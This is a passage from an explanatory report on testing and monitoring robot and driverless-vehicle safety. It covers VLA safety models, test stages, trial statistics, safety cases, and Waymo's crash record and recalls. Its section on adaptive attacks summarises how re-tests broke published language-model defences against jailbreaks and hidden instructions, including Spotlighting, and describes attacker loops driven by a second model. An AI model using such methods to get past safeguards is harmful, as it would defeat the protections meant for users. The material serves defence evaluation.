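Each side's argument depends on what happens in unfamiliar conditions, where learned safety has a mixed record. When Zhang and colleagues gave SafeVLA unfamiliar goals and instructions that it could almost never complete, it averaged 2.2 violations per run, compared with 71.7 for FLaRe. The model had learned some caution that did not depend on finishing the task. But new colours raised its violations per run from 0.4 to 1.8 on the pick-up task and from 1.9 to 3.1 on the finding task. On the fetching task, they rose to 15.3 from a baseline that the paper gives as 8.1 in one table and 9.0 in another.

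ShieldVLA was steadier than SafeVLA in tests with new colours and lighting. For the small wheeled robot, ShieldVLA's cost rose from 6.9 to 10.7, while SafeVLA's rose from 14.6 to 22.7. On the household robot's finding task, ShieldVLA's cost fell. These tests changed only the scene's appearance, a much smaller change than moving from a simulator to a real kitchen.

Learned modules that are separate from the robot's own model have the same difficulty with unfamiliar objects. The filter trained to prevent sweets from spilling failed on stiffer bags, and RoboGuard did much worse on household tasks than in its developers' own tests.

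A simple distance filter, by contrast, does not need to recognise anything. The delivery robot's second lidar cuts the power for a suitcase, a patient or an object that nobody has ever photographed, as long as it reflects the laser. This supports Kim and colleagues' claim about physical limits more strongly than their claim about judgements of meaning and context. The claim about physical limits is convincing for a machine that can hurt someone, but "necessary" is too strong for a robot too light and slow to do so.

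Google DeepMind's design combines safety training with a separate check. Its reasoning model learns about danger in training and also checks the VLA by refusing unsafe calls. Developers can likewise train the VLA to avoid hazards so that the distance filter seldom has to act, and keep the filter for when training fails. Tayal and Nambi intend ShieldVLA to run without the filter. In their best simulated task, 32 per cent of runs ended in failure or included a violation, which is far too many to justify removing the filter from a robot that works around people.

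## Testing defences before release

All of ShieldVLA's results come from simulators, so nobody knows how often it would fail in a real kitchen. Developers find this out in stages, starting with cheap tests that can't hurt anyone and moving to more realistic ones as the machine passes.

### The order of tests

| Stage | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded sensor data | People the perception software overlooks, and false alarms, over thousands of hours | Effects of the machine's own actions, because a recording carries on unchanged when the robot brakes |
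| Closed-loop simulation | Compounding errors, and conflicts between the planner and a filter | Anything the simulator leaves out, such as a reflection or a slippery floor |
| Real computers with simulated sensors | Delays, lost messages and backups that fail to take over | Sensor noise, friction and worn parts |
| Closed track or laboratory | Long braking distances, glare, and weakness to printed patches and lasers | Situations that nobody thought of staging |
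| Supervised pilot | Unexpected behaviour by real people, and hazards missing from the assessment | Failures too rare to happen during the pilot |

AVL (2025), which sells vehicle-testing systems, describes much the same sequence for cars, with an extra step in which a complete vehicle drives among simulated traffic.

Testing on real computers can reveal delays that simulation misses, because a simulator often pauses while the software computes. The hospital delivery robot must stop within 0.25 metres when it passes a doorway at 0.5 metres a second. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.16 metres. If the robot's own computer takes another 0.2 seconds when it is busy, the distance rises to 0.26 metres, and the robot fails a requirement that it met in every simulated run.

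When the machine fails a test, the developer should look for the earliest stage that can reproduce the failure, because repeating it there takes the least work. For the slow computer, the developer would add the measured delay to the simulator, confirm that the simulated robot also overshoots, correct the software and repeat every later stage. If no earlier stage reproduces the failure, the simulator or the recordings need correcting as well. How far back to go also depends on what has changed. New brake pads need new track tests, while a retrained perception model has to be tested again starting with the recordings.

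In a supervised pilot, a person rides along or walks behind the machine, ready to stop it. Aurora, a self-driving truck company, drove more than 3 million miles with safety drivers before it began driverless commercial runs in May 2025, according to FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road*. If the supervisor stops the machine early, the developer doesn't learn whether the safety filter would have worked, so the developer should replay the scene in simulation without the intervention.

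Simulation cannot replace the later stages of testing, according to guidance from the University of York. It is good at showing how a system reacts to known dangers but gives weaker evidence about unknown ones, so some tests with a real vehicle will always be necessary. Rules for driverless vehicles that a UN forum adopted in June 2026 require simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and manufacturers must also show that their virtual test tools are credible, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Under UN Regulation 185, which takes effect in January 2027, assessors check whether "the combined coverage of the testing results" is sufficient, as quoted in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*. These rules do not apply to hospital robots.

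### Comparing a machine with and without the defence

To measure a defence's effect, the developer should run the same machine with and without it, on the same tasks from the same starting positions. Matching the runs makes a small test more informative. Suppose the delivery robot hits something in 20 of 100 runs without a filter and in 12 of the same 100 with it. If the filter had no effect, two separate sets of 100 runs would still differ by at least this much about 12 per cent of the time. Matched runs might show that the filter prevented ten collisions and caused two new ones, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 4 per cent of the time. The developer should also study the two new collisions, which can't be identified from the totals alone.

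The test also needs harmless tasks, including borderline ones such as carrying a knife to the kitchen. Otherwise it will favour a defence that blocks almost everything, as RoboSafe did in the guardrail comparison. The developer should measure delay on the robot's own computer and record the slowest responses as well as the average. Feng and colleagues suggest testing a fallback by deliberately causing a fault, such as unplugging a sensor, and measuring how often and how quickly the machine recovers. For filters that rely on predictions, Liu and colleagues add a measure of how often the filter wrongly predicts that an action is safe.

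Defences with similar average scores can have very different worst cases, and an attacker will look for the worst case. In Zheng and colleagues' tests of patch removers, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard all averaged about 76 out of 100, but their lowest scores against any combination of patch and detector were 56 for NutNet, 47 for NAPGuard and 41 for PAD.

Developers also need a way to decide whether each test run succeeded. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews how well software does this. On one benchmark of robot-arm tasks, the best of 13 detectors built on vision-language models had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, which is the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures. If it were right 77 per cent of the time on both, and a robot failed in 5 per cent of runs, the detector would report failures in about 26 per cent. Even simple automatic checks can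 be wrong. In another analysis that the review cites, about a quarter of the failed runs involved a success condition that was missing from the instruction or contradicted it. Developers who use automatic checks should therefore have people review a sample of the results.

### Attacks designed to beat the defence

An attacker who learns about a defence will stop using the attacks it blocks. A fair test therefore gives the testers the defence's full design, a copy to practise on and plenty of time. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes the general method as a loop in which the testers propose attacks, run them against the defended system, score how close each came to succeeding, and use the best ones to produce the next set. The score has to account for the defence. Against a patch remover, for instance, it would reflect both whether the detector misses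 the person and whether the remover misses the patch.

A low success rate may also mean that the attack program is faulty. Success should rise when the testers have more attempts or a larger patch, and a patch that covers the whole image should hide a person every time. If it doesn't, the testers need to repair their attack before drawing any conclusion about the defence.

Defences have usually done badly in re-tests of this kind. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers repeatedly broke image-classifier defences from leading conferences with variants of simple, known attacks. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues had similar results when they re-tested 12 published language-model defences against jailbreaks and malicious instructions hidden in text. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the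 defences. One of the defences, Spotlighting, marks the trusted parts of the text and tells the model to concentrate on those. Standard attacks succeeded against it as little as 1 per cent of the time, but attacks adapted to it succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. People in a competition with over 500 participants also found 265 successful attacks on it by hand.

Research in 2026 has begun to treat adaptive attacks as standard. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) re-tests published safeguards with an attacker who knows how each one works and optimises the attack against the quantity that safeguard computes. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) uses a second language model as the attacker, which reads each reply and revises its next attempt.

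These results concern classifiers and chatbots, but lidar defences have followed the same pattern. Pulse fingerprinting stopped the original removal attack, then failed against one designed to defeat it. Adapting an attack to a robot is harder in one way, because each physical attempt takes time and may alert staff, but an attacker who buys the same model of robot can practise in private. Developers should test attacks on the complete machine as well as on its separate models. Tests of commercial traffic-sign recognition showed that attacks that work on a research model can fail on a product.

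### How many trials are enough

If a machine fails with probability p in each independent trial, its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the upper limit on the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence. For small p, the limit is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, for example, we can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 1 per cent. The 299 approaches in the delivery robot's requirements come from the exact formula.

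If one trial in the series fails, the developer needs 473 trials in total to reach the same conclusion. If the developer repairs the fault after trial 200, the count has to restart, because the earlier trials tested a different machine. 300 approaches to one dummy in one corridor may all succeed or fail for the same reason, so the developer should vary the dummy, the lighting, the floor and the load.

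#### Deaths per mile

Applied to road deaths, the rule gives enormous distances. In 2016 the research organisation RAND used US figures for 2013, when 32,719 people died on the roads. It calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate was no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. More recent rates come from NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) and from the National Safety Council, a non-profit organisation, in NSC's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*. They change the answer very little:

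| Source and period | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles without a death for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2013 data | 1.09 | 275 million |
| NHTSA, 2025 | 1.10 | 272 million |
| NHTSA, January to March 2026 | 0.99 | 303 million |
| NSC, January to June 2026 | 1.12 | 267 million |

NHTSA's 2025 figure is the best of these to compare with RAND's, because it covers a whole year and the rate is usually lowest in the first quarter. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover 272 million miles. Even if their death rate were half the human one, they would have only a 22 per cent chance of passing the test by covering that distance without a death.

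Injuries are more common than deaths, so a test based on them needs fewer miles. RAND counted 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles for human drivers, and at that rate 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a vehicle does no worse. Aurora's 3 million supervised miles fall short of that, and its safety drivers may have prevented some crashes. A fleet can realistically drive hundreds of millions of miles only after release, so a record such as Waymo's cannot serve as a release test.

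In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion among safety engineers, Philip Koopman (2025) listed further reasons to distrust the calculation. Each software update or change in the roads may invalidate earlier experience, companies have an incentive to choose favourable comparisons, and the human death rate is hard to determine. NHTSA's state estimates for early 2026 range from 0.38 deaths per 100 million miles in Alaska to 1.60 in Mississippi. The calculation would require 788 million miles at Alaska's rate and 187 million at Mississippi's.

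A reply in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* defended a limited use of the calculation, which can show that many claims would rest on far too few miles even if the software and the roads never changed. The reply also argued that engineers should ask how much the driving adds to their prior confidence, since nobody puts a car on the road without other evidence. This seems right, but it makes the quality of the earlier tests more important.

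### Finding rare failures faster

Most miles driven by a car and most trips a robot makes down a corridor are uneventful, so a developer can learn more by testing difficult ones. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) argues that ordinary road testing is necessary but covers rare incidents poorly, and recommends scenarios designed to reveal defects.

One method is to search for failures in simulation. A program varies details such as when a person steps out, how fast they walk and how dark the corridor is, and records how close the robot comes to the person in each run. It keeps changing the details in the direction that reduces this distance until the robot hits somebody. The developer can then study the failure, but does not learn how often it would happen. The choice of scenarios also affects which system looks best. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025)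 found significant discrepancies between the systems' results in critical traffic situations and their scores on the Carla Leaderboard, a widely used simulated driving test.

Importance sampling makes dangerous cases common in the test and then corrects for it. If p(x) is how often situation x occurs in real use and q(x) how often it occurs in the test, the estimated failure rate over N runs is

(1/N) × Σ fail(x) × p(x)/q(x)

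where fail(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose somebody steps out right in front of the delivery robot once in 10,000 doorways, and the robot hits them one time in 20. The true rate is then one collision in 200,000 doorways. If the simulator makes a person step out in half of all runs, 1,000 runs will produce about 25 collisions. Each one counts for 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 25 × 0.0002/1,000, or one in 200,000. Ordinary simulation would need about 5 million runs to produce 25 collisions, so the method is 5,000 times faster.

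Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues published a much more sophisticated version for cars in *Nature* in 2023, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres when these were most likely to cause a crash, and removed uneventful moments from the training data. A real car then drove on test tracks among these simulated vehicles. The method estimated safety 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving would.

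The speed-up depends on knowing how often each situation really occurs. If the simulation assumes that people step out in front of the robot at one doorway in 10,000, but the real rate is one in 1,000, the estimated collision rate will be ten times too low. If the simulated people never fall over, no amount of sampling will show how the robot responds to a patient on the floor.

### How well simulation predicts real performance

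Researchers usually test several robot models both in a simulator and on the real robot. They check whether the models rank the same in both, how closely the two sets of scores rise and fall together (the correlation, r, which is 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship), and whether the success rates themselves match.

The order tends to carry over, but the rates often don't. *SimFoundry* (2026) describes software that builds simulated copies of real scenes, and gives these results for robot arms:

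| Task and model | Success in reality | Success in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking dishware, π₀ | 100% | 34% |
| Stacking dishware, π₀.₅ | 100% | 64% |
| Stacking dishware, GR00T N1.6 | 40% | 0% |
| Storing a marker pen, π₀ | 48% | 4% |
| Storing a marker pen, π₀.₅ | 60% | 20% |
| Storing a marker pen, GR00T N1.6 | 32% | 0% |

The correlations are high, at 0.88 for the dishware task and 0.92 for the pen task, but a developer relying on the simulator would have concluded that GR00T N1.6 could do neither.

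Other simulators match real results more closely. In *DREAM* (2026), simulation ranked three models correctly on two tasks, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, though its success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points lower than in reality. The lowest correlation in *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) was 0.897. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) tested a neural-network simulator and also found strong correlations, but the robots scored slightly higher in simulation than in reality. For safety, this error is worse than underestimating performance because it makes a machine look better than it is.

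With only three models, a simulator that ranked them at random would get the order right one time in six. The studies also measured how often robots completed tasks, not how often they hurt someone. A simulator can reproduce a failure that happens in every third run and still be wrong about one that happens once in 10,000. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) proposes the more relevant standard of whether changes to the scene, the layout or the wording of the instruction cause the same pattern of failures in simulation and in the real world.

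For now, developers of robot arms can reasonably use a simulator to choose between versions and find failures, but should use physical trials to estimate the failure rate. It is less certain that a simulator can predict how much a defence helps, because these comparisons ranked models rather than defences. They also provide no evidence about driving simulators.

### Safety cases

A developer brings all this evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a machine is safe enough for a particular use. The developer divides an overall claim into sub-claims and supports each with evidence. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, provides "assessment criteria to determine the acceptability of a safety case" (quoted in *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, 2025), but the developer still has to write the argument.

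One claim for the delivery robot might be that it will not injure a person who steps out of a doorway:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | How a reviewer could challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot travels at no more than 0.5 m/s near doorways | Speed records from the pilot | The doorway limit comes from a map on the main computer, which an intruder could change. The separate safety controller enforces only the 1.5 m/s limit |
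| The second lidar detects anyone who steps out | 299 approaches to dummies without contact | The dummies did not include a person crawling below the beam |
| The robot stops within 0.25 m | Braking tests, and delays measured on the real computer | The tests used a dry floor and an empty robot with new brakes |
| If the robot does touch someone, the contact is too gentle to injure them | Force measurements compared with the limits for industrial robots | The limits describe pain in healthy adults, not falls by frail patients |

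The argument needs the sub-claim about gentle contact because the robot could still hit someone even if the other sub-claims were true. The robot takes 0.16 metres to stop from 0.5 metres a second, so it will touch anyone who steps out less than 0.16 metres in front of it. A light push that would not hurt a nurse could knock over a patient with a walking frame. The developer could slow the robot further or keep it at least half a metre from any wall with a doorway.

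Confidence in the overall claim can also be lower than confidence in each sub-claim. If the developer is 95 per cent confident in each of the four sub-claims, confidence that all of them hold could be as low as 80 per cent.

### What outside reviewers have found

Few outsiders have been able to examine a complete safety case for a driverless vehicle. Aurora said in 2025 that it would not launch driverless trucks until it had completed its safety case (Axios, *How safe is safe enough?*, 2025), and it has published the structure of that case. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* notes that Aurora wrote the published version for outside audiences and gave no evidence for its claims. Readers can therefore judge whether Aurora chose the right sub-claims, but not whether those sub-claims are true.

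Waymo (2025) reported that the certification company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme. The auditors read policy documents, interviewed staff and confirmed that the programme followed an industry guide and an international standard, ISO 15026-2. This is useful evidence that Waymo manages its safety case carefully. But the audit covered how Waymo produces and manages the safety case, and Waymo did not report that the auditors repeated any tests or reached their own view of how safe the cars are. When somebody asked on a safety engineers' mailing list whether Waymo had a public, externally verified safety case, Peter Ladkin (2025) replied in *Waymo cars coming to London* that he did not know.

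The shortage of independent review matters more as regulators come to rely on safety cases. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the UN rules emphasise the safety case instead of setting a single performance threshold. A record of the UN negotiations published by GlobalAutoRegs describes rules that rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after release. This approach lets regulators consider hazards that no standard test includes, but only if assessors have the access and expertise to challenge the safety case.

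On a more basic level, Koopman's *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?* (2025) questions a common definition under which a safety case shows that a system is safe "in a given operating environment", because autonomous machines work in environments that keep changing and that nobody can fully describe. The delivery robot's safety case depends on a map of the hospital's doorways, so a new doorway missing from the map would invalidate part of the case.

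## Monitoring deployed fleets and correcting faults

Some failures are too rare to happen in a pilot, and others start only when the surroundings change. The developer therefore has to keep collecting evidence while the machine is in service, decide in advance what will make it stop, and check that each repair worked. Nearly all the published evidence about this stage is about driverless cars, and most of it comes from Waymo.

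### Warning signs, stages and pause rules

Injuries are a poor warning sign because they are rare and come too late. For the hospital delivery robot, the developer could instead count hard stops near people, power cuts triggered by the second lidar, and times when staff had to push the robot aside. Near misses need a fixed definition, such as passing within 0.3 metres of a person at more than 0.5 metres a second. Otherwise the count depends on who was watching. The developer should also divide every count by the number of trips, because a busier robot will have more of these events.

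Any contact with a person should pause the robot at once. For near misses, the developer can set a threshold. Suppose the robot makes 200 trips a day and normally has two near misses every 1,000 trips, or five days. If the rate stayed the same, a rule that pauses the robot after six near misses in five days would be triggered by chance in about one five-day period in 60. If the rate tripled, the rule would pause the robot within five days about 55 per cent of the time. A lower threshold would detect the change sooner but needlessly interrupt deliveries more often. The developer should choose the threshold before release, when there is less pressure to keep the robot running.

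Expanding a fleet in stages limits how many people a hidden fault can affect. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports that the state's April 2026 rules require 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before a company can apply to deploy driverless cars. The distances for heavy trucks are ten times longer. In the cities where Waymo operates, human drivers have an estimated 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. A car that was equally safe would average 0.2 injury crashes in 50,000 miles, so a clean record over that distance is very weak evidence about injuries. Near misses and software failures are more informative at this stage.

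### Crash reports and recalls in the United States

Since 2021, a standing order from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. A third amendment took effect after 16 June 2025, according to Waymo's release notes. It gives companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes and drops the requirement to report minor crashes with less than $1,000 of damage.

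The order covers crashes, so a traffic violation that doesn't cause one usually does not appear in the federal data. The Verge Today gives the example of a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026.

Recalls fill part of this gap. A company that finds a safety defect must notify NHTSA and explain how it discovered the defect and how it will fix it. For a driverless fleet, the fix is usually a software update that doesn't require a garage visit. NHTSA publishes these notifications, and they are the best public record of how a company handles its faults.

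California is adding its own reporting requirements. A December 2025 draft of the state's new rules required companies to report driving-system failures monthly while testing driverless cars and quarterly after deployment, according to Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*. The final rules also let local emergency officials declare temporary zones that driverless cars must leave or avoid, Sierra Daily News reported.

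### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo's safety data page compares their crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance. The crash counts below are approximate, and some were calculated from the percentages and differences on that page.

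| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury when one vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |

The figures include crashes regardless of fault. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were rear-end collisions, and a car stopped at a red light can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

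#### How the human comparison works

The human figures come from police crash reports and traffic estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. They cover passenger vehicles and exclude freeways. In simplified form, the expected number of injury crashes is

Σ mᵢhᵢ / (1 − u)

where mᵢ is the number of miles Waymo drove in area i, hᵢ the rate of police-reported injury crashes there, and u the share of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. NHTSA estimates u at 32 per cent.

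Weighting by area can change the human crash rate used for comparison a lot. Suppose human drivers in a city have one injury crash per million miles in the suburbs and six in the centre, and do 80 per cent of their driving in the suburbs. Their average is two per million miles. A robotaxi fleet that does 90 per cent of its driving in the centre should be compared with a human rate of 5.5 per million miles.

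The comparison also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022, US police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Comparing a fleet's crashed-vehicle rate with the national crash rate would make the fleet look far worse than it is.

San Francisco strongly affects the total. It accounts for 30 per cent of Waymo's miles but 54 per cent of the injury crashes expected of human drivers, because the human rate there is 6.71 per million miles, compared with 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo's reduction would be about 73 per cent without San Francisco, about 74 per cent without the correction for unreported crashes, and about 60 per cent without either. The conclusion that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers therefore does not depend on either choice.

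#### Serious injuries and deaths

Only three crashes caused a serious injury or death, so chance has a larger effect on this comparison. The 95 per cent confidence interval for a count of three is about 0.6 to 8.8. Compared with 58 expected crashes, this is a reduction of 85 to 99 per cent. Waymo uses the police report to classify a crash as serious, and leaves the crash out of this category if it cannot obtain the report. Including a few missing cases would make the reduction smaller, but the count would still be below the expected 58.

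This conclusion is fairly new. A peer-reviewed study by Kusano and colleagues (2025), whose authors include Waymo staff, covered 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. It reported 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. But there were only two such cases, and the result came with the caveat that "more miles are needed", as The Verge News reported.

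Waymo's page gives no separate rate for deaths. At the 2025 national average of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. By the calculation used for release tests, even zero deaths over that distance would not quite show that Waymo's death rate is no higher than the average. The national average is also a poor comparison for city streets, because it includes freeways and country roads.

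#### Criticism and replies

Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars use only city roads that the company has already mapped. Waymo replies that its figures for human drivers come from the same places. This makes the comparison fair but limits it to those places, and none of the five cities has much snow. Waymo also cannot adjust for higher crash rates late at night, because the public traffic estimates are annual averages.

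Another objection is that the human figures include drunk, tired and distracted drivers and old cars. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on current traffic, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. This is a good answer for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, but less helpful to a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober taxi driver. Waymo says that no public data exist for taxi and ride-hailing drivers. In separate research, it has compared its cars with a model of an always-attentive driver, and worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re to compare its cars' insurance claims with those for the newest human-driven cars.

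Waymo also produces the analysis itself, but it uses crash reports that NHTSA publishes and has described the method in peer-reviewed papers. Anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation, though they still have to rely on Waymo to report its crashes and mileage correctly.

#### Why no single defence can take the credit

Waymo's record, like any record of real use, is evidence about the whole operation on the streets where its cars drive. To measure the lidar's contribution, for instance, Waymo would have to run otherwise identical cars without lidar on the same streets. The emergency-braking studies could isolate one defence because carmakers had sold cars both with and without it, millions of each.

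The human benchmark excludes freeways, so the record provides little evidence about driving there. The record would also not reveal a fault that has not yet hurt anyone. Waymo's two best-documented faults are of this kind.

### Cars that passed stopped school buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo's cars stopped, but some then drove on too early. The company explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars have a feature that moves them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how they predict what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and moved the car out of the way.

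The feature had worked acceptably before, and better prediction was presumably meant to make the cars safer. The fault came from combining the two, which is the kind of hazard STPA is used to find.

On 22 September 2025, Waymo's monitoring recorded the earliest known case of one of its cars passing a stopped school bus. The same month, an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of another Waymo car driving round a school bus, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Since the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA considered it highly likely that other cases had occurred.

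Waymo's engineers identified the cause that month. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided to release a correction without waiting for the next regular update, and all 3,067 affected vehicles had it by 17 November. The new software prioritises staying still for a school bus over getting out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault, and no collisions.

Austin's school district had meanwhile documented 19 cases and asked Waymo to stop driving when children were travelling to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked whether the company would comply and whether it planned a recall. Waymo filed a recall on 10 December, after the update was complete.

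#### The incidents continued

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a bus that was picking up children. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US accident investigator.

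The November update could not have prevented this, because a person's wrong answer caused it. A developer who tested only whether cars still moved to avoid blocking buses would have concluded that the problem was solved. The test needs to check whether cars stay stopped until the lights go off, whatever might make them move. Waymo could also have the car reject a person's "No" when its cameras still detect flashing lights.

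In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The update may still have reduced the rate of incidents, because the period afterwards was much longer. For example, if there were 20 incidents in the two months before the update was complete and 25 in the ten months afterwards, the monthly rate would have fallen by 75 per cent. The real numbers are not public because NHTSA's filing conceals the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026). A proper comparison would also have to account for how many stopped buses the cars met.

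Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is encouraging, but offences can go unrecorded, and schools close for much of the summer. The query remains open. NHTSA and the NTSB are separately investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

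### Cars that entered freeway construction closures

The freeway fault came back after Waymo had corrected it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the spring events and the June remedy. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the dates of the autumn events.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures |
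| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes | Restricted freeway driving again, updated the software from 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more entries into closed lanes | Updated the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three cars entered a closure marked with cones | Halted freeway driving nationwide after California's order |

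In May, some Waymo cars gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, and some failed to recognise the construction zone. Waymo's June software improved recognition, gave construction zones priority over other hazards and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also changed how it identified planned closures in advance, and let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered one.

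Waymo's update of 6 November was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars drove into a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In another incident that week, a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. It is unclear why the update was not enough to prevent these incidents.

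California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo, which had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, then suspended it everywhere (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

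On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles over closed freeway lanes while still working on the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events. A second recall, filed the same day, covered cars that did not respond properly to police officers' hand signals. Waymo had finished the update for that fault on 6 November. At the end of November the cars were still off the freeways, and California will keep its restriction until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem.

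#### What a pause rule could have changed

Waymo restricted freeway driving within a day or so of each large group of entries in the spring, but in the autumn it kept driving on freeways through eight more. If it had decided in June to pause again after a second entry following the update, its cars would not have been on Highway 101 on 9 November. This is easier to say in hindsight, and customers wanted freeway rides, but that is a reason to settle such rules in advance.

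The entries also came in groups, because several cars met the same closure. Five events in Phoenix happened on one day, as did all seven in May. As soon as one car enters a closure, the company can route every other car away from it, which might have prevented several of the later entries on each of those days. But the grouping makes it harder to judge whether a repair worked, because a month without entries may only mean that the cars met few confusing closures. To measure whether the June update helped, Waymo would need to know how many closures its cars met before and after it, and how many they handled correctly.

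### Other driverless fleets

No other driverless fleet has a published record of comparable size. Companies with California permits logged more than 9 million test miles in the year to 30 November 2025, 4.192 million of them driverless, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. At the rate for human drivers in Waymo's cities, the companies together would have had about 16 injury crashes over those driverless miles, too few to rank them even if they had all driven on the same streets.

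Aurora's supervised miles are not comparable either, because its trucks mostly do a different job. The federal crash reports do not solve the problem, because they include crashes but not miles driven. A company with ten reported crashes may be safer than one with two if it drove ten times as far. Researchers can therefore calculate a crash rate only for companies that publish their driverless mileage by city and type of road.

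### Injuries involving robots

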